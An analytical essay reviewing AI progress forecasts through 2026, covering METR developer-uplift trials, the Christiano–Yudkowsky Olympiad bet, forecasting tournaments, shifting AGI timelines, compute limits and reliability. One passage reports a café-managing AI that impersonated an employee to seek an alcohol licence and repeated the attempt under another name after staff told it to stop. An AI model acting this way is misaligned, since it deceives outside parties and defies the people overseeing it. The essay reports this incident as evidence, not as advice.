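Both intervals include no effect, but the researchers believed the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic ones stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also struggled to say how long a task had taken them.

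The refusals are decent evidence, though not proof, that the tools had become useful, since these people were turning down money. But the developers in the first trial had mostly liked their tools as well, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. People may refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. The improvement among the returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is better evidence of a change, though the two groups weren't identical and neither estimate is precise.

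METR has since tried other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard doesn't matter much, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for value was only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR asked the question. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the first trial, which found a slowdown in a different group.

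Few of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design can show how much better one model is than another, but not how either compares with working without AI.

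### Impressive and useful

Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI is becoming impressive at the pace predicted by people with short timelines, but useful at the pace predicted by people with long ones. His remark fits some kinds of work much better than others.

By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding up software developers, and developers were certainly producing more code, but much less of the gain reached the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

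Chen and Stratton found a likely reason in code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. After firms introduced agents, requests to merge code rose by 23% and comments per request by 35%, so the total number of comments rose by about two-thirds. Only 14% more staff took part in reviewing. The average wait rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. For programming, Patel's remark is roughly right if "useful" means producing more finished software, but too pessimistic if it means helping to write code.

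Amodei told Patel in 2026 that AI had improved about as fast as he expected over three years, but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted how far it would go in code.

The remark fits other office work best, because test scores rose far ahead of actual use. It describes the models fairly well, but it implies a division between forecasters that hardly existed on this subject. AI 2027 and Marcus had both predicted unreliable agents, so the outcome did not favor people with long timelines in particular.

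The unexpectedly high revenue of 2025 is the main evidence against Patel. But revenue may not show that the tools were useful, because the developers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. Renewals in 2026 and 2027 should be more informative than the first purchases of 2025, because companies will have had more time to find out how useful the tools are.

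## Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 that came due in 2025

Most people who made predictions about AI in 2025 did so within a few months of the start of the year, but a few made theirs in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Many of these early forecasters made predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country enters six school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold.

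### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in late 2021 about how AI would develop. Christiano expected many small improvements, with the economy growing visibly faster before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought AI could become far more capable quite suddenly. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the debate, in which Rob Bensinger described one idea behind the gradual view as "innovations are almost always low-impact".

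Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that the world economy would double within four years, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world ended. Their disagreement about how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad was one of the few that would be settled soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher and gave no figure for the hardest problem.

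Both men thought gold was unlikely. The likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor if it happened, and 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's if it didn't. Christiano at first suggested that people who had trusted the two men equally should change their weights by those amounts. A commenter thought this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

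He also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a very fast rise to superhuman AI) from 30% to 50%. But he thought the result would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people already work, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

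### The results of July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of Gemini called Deep Think. Both systems solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, a combinatorics problem. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, five with full marks.

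OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade its proofs independently, and they agreed on the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed the result, though OpenAI published the proofs for anyone to check. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's answers by the standards they use for students. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that the coordinators confirmed only the answers, not how the system had produced them. DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

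The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned against comparing such results with each other or with the students' scores when the companies had not disclosed their methods beforehand. A team of students would do much better if its leader could submit the best of several attempts, or withdraw without telling anyone after a bad day. These are good reasons to doubt exact comparisons, but they don't make it likely that either system failed to write five correct proofs, since anyone can read the proofs.

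The gold cutoff that year was 35 points, so either system would have won silver if it had lost one point. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI noted that over 15% of contestants had solved problem 3, more than had solved any problem 3 in the previous ten years. With a harder problem 3, both systems might have scored 28, as DeepMind's specialised systems had in 2024. In 2022, Christiano thought AI might get gold in an easy year because it would have four Olympiads to try. For that reason, he made his more confident prediction about the hardest problem, and that prediction was correct.

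A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition had described an AI scoring 35 points on the five easier problems of the 2015 Olympiad but having no hope of solving the combinatorics problem. But the commenter was imagining a program with separate tools for geometry and equations. The 2025 systems were language models, which Christiano had thought very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems.

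The result is clearer evidence against Christiano's dates than against his view that progress is gradual. DeepMind's systems had reached silver standard a year earlier, but they needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took two to three days. Going from there to gold in ordinary language within the time limit was fast, but the silver result had given plenty of warning.

Some mathematicians doubted that Olympiad skill would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student, his gold medal had not made him useful to the researchers there.

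### How expectations moved before the result

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a series of median forecasts for the year in which an AI would first win gold.

| Forecast made in | Median forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

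The error shrank from 18 years to one as the event approached, with most of the correction coming between July 2021 and July 2022. From then on, forecasters still expected the wait to be two to two and a half times its actual length. Because all four forecasts were of the same event, they are much weaker evidence than four separate misses would be.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more optimistic at first. Soon after Christiano published the bet, one of them pushed the price of a yes down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's probability. The early price may not mean much because, as that trader noted, betting on such a distant question ties up money for a long time.

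Traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reacted strongly to news such as DeepMind's silver-standard result in July 2024. The implied probability was 69% around then, but had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, a few days before the exam. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved as yes once Christiano agreed that an AI had won gold.

Traders had become less confident during the year in which AI reached gold. This may have been reasonable given the public evidence, because the deadline was close and publicly available models did badly on the new problems. xAI's Grok 4, for example, scored 11.9%. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the techniques were so new that the result had surprised many of his colleagues.

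The price also depended on the rules. Earlier in 2025, Christiano had written that he would give no partial credit, hold the system to four and a half hours a day, and not let a company run a hundred systems and report whichever did best. A trader who expected AI to be good enough could still doubt that a company would meet these conditions in time.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, put the Olympiad question to a much larger group in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

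By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests. Three of the tests are MATH (competition problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

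| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They weren't independent, since better language models raised all the scores. But the joint probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely outcome, so it was at most 2.3% based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% based on the experts'. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors, even if the four outcomes were strongly correlated.

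They may have forecast low scores partly because they expected slow growth in training spending and slow improvement in methods. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by about 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters also expected better methods to make computing power 1.2 to 1.6 times as effective each year, compared with 1.6 to 4.5 times in Epoch's estimate.

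The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate, so they may simply have expected faster technological progress in general.

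Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

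The organisers had hoped to learn whose views about existential risk deserved more trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy scores combined questions on AI benchmarks with questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone unusually good at forecasting AI could have an ordinary overall score. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

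### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had created MATH, began a contest in August 2021. He paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. At the time, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised by their optimism. His student Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's work on the 2025 Olympiad, predicted 30% for 2025 and thought everybody else's forecasts were too high.

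The best score on the MATH dataset was 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% in June 2023, so AI passed the 2025 forecast at least two years early. By March 2025, the median forecast for that year on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 97.2%.

The first miss, unlike the later ones, depended heavily on timing. Google's Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the first question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have seemed too optimistic.

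In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared forecasts from several groups. He had made his own forecasts for 2023 in July 2022, by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step working, and estimating how much each would add. The results fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and he was grading his own forecasts. The tournament also hadn't asked about 2023, so he had to judge its participants by how plausible their 2024 forecasts looked a year later.

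Some of the superforecasters' errors came from old information. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because most of them hadn't heard that Minerva had already reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar error when they started from outdated revenue figures.

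Errors in the contest didn't grow steadily with the length of the forecast. The MATH forecast was 38 percentage points too low after less than a year, 49 points too low after two years and, if the 2025 score was near 97%, about 45 points too low after four. Scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall short. Errors in dates have no such limit, which partly explains why the 2021 forecast for Olympiad gold could be off by 18 years.

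### A base rate or a set of memorable misses?

These examples are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence that people generally underestimate AI. Christiano said that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most. Even if Christiano's forecasts were right on average, an opponent looking for the one that seemed most wrong would tend to find one that was too low. Christiano also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a subject he knew well, a mistake he partly corrected within a week by looking at the problems. Even so, he described public progress in mathematics since then as near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

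Questions about dates also make underestimates of AI progress more visible than overestimates. A question about when AI will win gold resolves only once AI has won it, so forecasts that put a milestone too early are less likely to appear in lists of resolved questions. If AI had failed to win gold in 2025, the superforecasters' low probability would have seemed right, but hardly anybody would have written about it.

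*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) is the broadest check. Prieto took 69 resolved questions from a set of forecasts commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy and examined where the true values fell within the forecasters' ranges. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but by little enough that it could be chance. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. He also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did.

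Some of those overestimates may be less relevant. One set of questions used a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. Still, the forecasts that were too high were often far too high, with the true value more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the forecast range than between the bottom tenth and the middle. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, which is another reason to doubt that the large misses were caused only by how far ahead people were forecasting.

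Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest also overestimated progress on a benchmark that measured how accurately systems recognize images altered to fool them. They expected the best score to be 70.4% by June 2022, but it was 66.6%. This error attracted much less attention than the MATH result, perhaps because slow progress is less newsworthy.

Not everyone underestimated progress in mathematics, either. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* turned out to be right. One commenter on Christiano's post gave gold a 30% chance, and another thought most deep learning researchers would give it a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%.

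Forecasters in the early 2020s do seem to have tended to underestimate progress on language and mathematics benchmarks, when scores were very low and few people had yet tried hard to raise them. That tendency doesn't extend to everything connected with AI, and later forecasts can't be corrected simply by raising them. Going by the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, raising all five of the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts by ten percentage points, or the equivalent on RE-Bench, would have improved two and made three worse.

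## From the pace of one year to the date of human-level AI

Even with an exact measure of how much AI improved in 2025, forecasters would still have to guess how many more years of similar progress it will take to reach human-level AI. During 2025 and 2026, many forecasters moved their dates by a year or more, and some moved them both earlier and later, while measured progress stayed fairly steady.

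### How the expected dates moved

After o3's scores, many people expected human-level AI sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and AI 2027 came out a month later. By the autumn the mood had changed. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalls that the public thought GPT-5 was a flop and found agents too unreliable to use.

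In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to get them working. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The second statement was about programming and didn't include a new date, so it isn't necessarily the complete reversal that Wiblin takes it to be. Someone could believe both that coding agents had suddenly become very good and that other kinds of agent were still years away.

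Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, caused much of the change. As far as Wiblin could tell, companies had made no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. He thinks the models had simply become less likely to fail at each step of a long job. If a job has 100 steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time finishes it 74% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore go unnoticed for months and then seem sudden.

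Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no similarly abrupt change. The best score rose from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since September 2024.

A steady trend can still be a good reason to change a forecast date. Anyone who had feared in October that progress would soon stall should have worried less as each new model arrived on schedule. But this justifies only a gradual shift over many months, and opinion moved much faster.

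Members of the AI Futures Project have repeatedly forecast the same milestone, the automated coder, so changes in their forecasts are easier to follow. They define it as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group published its new model. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

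A simple version of the method that AI Futures Project trusted most by then assumes that AI's speed-up of programmers, minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up, and 20 is Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up that an automated coder would bring. He put u at 2 and the doubling time at five months, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. Anthropic's staff had given an average estimate of 4 in April, which would give September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, comes from METR's second trial and gives spring 2030. The forecasts of people who agree on everything except how useful AI is to programmers today could therefore differ by two and a half years.

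Two other methods, extrapolating the trends in time horizons and in revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same people used their judgement to choose the numbers for all three methods. They acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Other groups changed their forecasts less, or differently. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI later during part of this period. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a ten-level scale where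 level 8 is a technology like electricity. Both increases were small, even though the nine months between the surveys included what Karpathy called a "magnitude-9 earthquake".

Wiblin brought his own dates forward by about a year. In January 2026, fully automated AI research in 2027 would have shocked him. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that AI was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2021, and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Both men were describing what they couldn't rule out, not giving median forecasts.

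### What each date refers to

The milestones behind these dates are quite different.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, September 2026 | AGI, with no stated test | About now |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", which matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
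| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI, which outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 |

Without a test for AGI, people can disagree about whether it has already arrived. Brockman said that people would probably look back and decide AGI was created at about the time of GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both his statement and the view of ARC Prize, whose puzzles Astra had largely mastered. ARC Prize doesn't regard this result as proof of AGI, because its closed puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

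The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An automated coder has to replace only the software engineers at one company, while the panel's AGI has to cover every office occupation, be on sale, and exist in the view of most of the panel.

The forecasts also come with different conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down. The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the panel's median date was 2050, and its quartiles were 2039 and 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore half of 80%, or 40%. If we draw a straight line between the median and the upper quartile, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

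But differences in definition do not seem to explain most of the spread, because harder milestones do not always have later dates. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, yet Anthropic expected powerful AI more than 20 years earlier. Forecasts also differed when the definition was nearly the same. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's description precise enough to test and gave it a 6% chance of being met by early 2027, while Anthropic seemed to mean something like 50%.

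The panel also expected slow progress on METR's time horizon, which everyone defines the same way. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. During the survey, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which Mythos had almost reached in May. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months and less than ten if it doubles every seven. So the experts either expected the trend to slow soon or hadn't followed it closely.

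The wording of a survey also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Introducing LEAP* that its panel gave a 28% chance to a slow-progress scenario. A reader pointed out that the institute had instead asked panel members how likely each scenario was to be the best match for what happened. The institute agreed to correct this.

### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Most jobs contain few of the checkable problems that suit reinforcement learning. A manager may wait months to find out whether a decision worked, and may never know. If training on mathematics and code also makes models better at this kind of work, current methods could be enough for human-level AI. If it doesn't, AI could become superb at programming but remain poor at management. Wiblin thinks the largest uncertainty may be whether the skills carry over.

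Optimists can point to GDPval, a set of tasks covering 44 occupations that OpenAI commissioned from people with at least 14 years' experience. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI systems, which may favor AI answers more than people would, though less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers. GDPval's tasks are also clear and self-contained, so somebody else has already worked out what needs to be done.

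Vending-Bench 2 leaves more of that part to the model, which runs a simulated vending machine business starting with $500. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take models past that level. But a higher balance doesn't always mean better business sense. The best strategy is an odd one that involves talking suppliers into almost giving their stock away, and some newer models did worse because their makers had trained them to behave more ethically.

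Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café couldn't cook them. It tried to get an alcohol licence by posing as an employee of Andon Labs, and after the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

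The losses alone don't prove much, because many new cafés run by people also fail and nobody ran a second café in the same place with a human manager. The kind of mistake is more informative. According to Wiblin, the shop's AI manager, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, for which training provides the least feedback.

METR gave the pessimists more evidence in November 2026, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and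 Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He found that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success had grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which had released less detail.

This evidence makes it hard to doubt that AI is worse at messy work, but forecasters need to know whether the gap is closing. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and tidier software tasks, which supports the optimists, but even their messier tasks were much tidier than running a café. Naam's comparison supports the pessimists but covers only a few months. Wiblin points out that nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work, so it isn't clear what "20% better" at one and "10% better" at the other would mean.

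### Whether AI's help with AI research compounds

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI could speed it up further. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that each member of its staff was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. But the studies of software companies showed that a large increase in code can produce only a small increase in finished work.

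Research also involves deciding what to try. Anthropic found that when its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When they thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time. The first figure is flattering, since it is easier to improve on choices that people already consider mistakes, and AI systems also judged which direction was better.

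Sceptics about compounding think computing power would hold it back. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't create more chips. Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Problems also get harder as a field advances. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. The pace of progress had stayed roughly constant over that decade, so researchers seem to have needed enormous gains in productivity just to maintain it. Wiblin thinks automating all of Anthropic's staff might only double its pace of progress, or might increase it ten or twenty times.

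Mythos represented roughly six months of progress in three, which at first looked like evidence of compounding. But the next model, two months later, was back on the old trend, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily. In July, Wiblin therefore thought Mythos had jumped ahead because it was an unusually large model.

By contrast, METR's later investigation at Anthropic, which also covered unreleased models, found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interval was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi reports that the findings persuaded many people to expect human-level AI sooner.

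This is better evidence than employees' impressions, and it makes the most sceptical position harder to defend. But a single doubling is roughly what Wiblin's sceptics would accept. For progress to compound, the multiplier has to keep rising, and the interval is too wide to show whether it is rising. Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks removed from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this argument.

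### Whether computing power can keep growing

The case for continued growth is mostly financial. AI companies and cloud providers were on course to spend perhaps $600 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. The rental price of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip had risen 50% since December 2025, though computing power usually gets about 30% cheaper each year. Demand evidently exceeded supply. By the autumn, Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion, half of it due before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

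The case against starts with the supply of chips. Wiblin says that the world's computing power for AI was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grew by only 20%. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles, but they can do this only until they are using nearly all of the supply. If AI used a tenth of the world's advanced chips, and the number it used doubled every year while total output grew by 20% a year, it would need all of them in about four and a half years. After that, computing power could grow only through better chips and more factories.

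Wiblin expects something like this by around 2030. If he is right, it would have little effect on a forecast that human-level AI needs three more years of growth, but needing six years of growth instead of three would push the date back by much more than three years.

The money could also run short earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and its computing commitments came to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). The shortfall doesn't show that the spending will stop, but meeting the commitments depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

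### How reliable AI has to be

METR emphasises the 50% time horizon because it can estimate that point most precisely, but employers expect people to succeed at far more than half of their tasks. METR's curve shows roughly how long requiring a higher success rate would delay the date of human-level AI. Redwood Research expected the trend to reach 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. The curve through those two points gives the following figures.

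| Success rate | Longest task at that rate | Doublings until 16-hour tasks | Time, at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 3 hours | 2.4 | 10 months |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 3.8 | 15 months |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 8.0 | 32 months |

The last row extrapolates the curve far beyond the range where METR has good data, so four minutes is not a serious estimate. Still, two people who agree about the trend could differ by nearly two years on when AI can do two-day tasks, just because one requires 80% reliability and the other 99%.

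A good argument for accepting a lower success rate is that a company can run a model several times and keep the attempt that works, provided it can recognise that attempt cheaply. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found AI's successful work on METR's tasks cost about 3% of what a person's would, and that this share had stayed about the same as the tasks got longer. At that price, a company could pay for about thirty attempts before a person became cheaper.

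But repeated attempts help only with tasks that a model sometimes gets right. At its 50% horizon, a model typically fails about a third of the tasks on every attempt, and a company that had dismissed all its staff would have nobody to do them. Repeated attempts also require an easy way to check the results, which messy work lacks. Tests can pick the best of thirty programs, but a café owner can't run the same month thirty times and keep the best result. Anyone who doubts that AI's gains will carry over to messy work therefore has reason to demand a higher success rate too.

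### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts in Planned Obsolescence for the end of 2026, with ranges for most of them. They are a useful test of how far a careful person can extrapolate from one year's pace.

| Measure | Cotra's median | Her 20th to 80th percentiles | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Uncertain, because METR's older tasks can't measure reliably above 16 hours |
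| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | none given | 167 in September |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | About $131 billion without xAI, from figures that aren't fully comparable |
| Americans naming technology as the most important problem | 2% | 1% to 7% | No visible rise by August |

Cotra's time horizon forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was a compromise between two trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months from there, the long-run trend, gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months, the more recent trend, gives about 47. Her forecast implies a doubling time of just under six months. She leaned towards the long-run trend because she wasn't sure that the recent speed-up was real.

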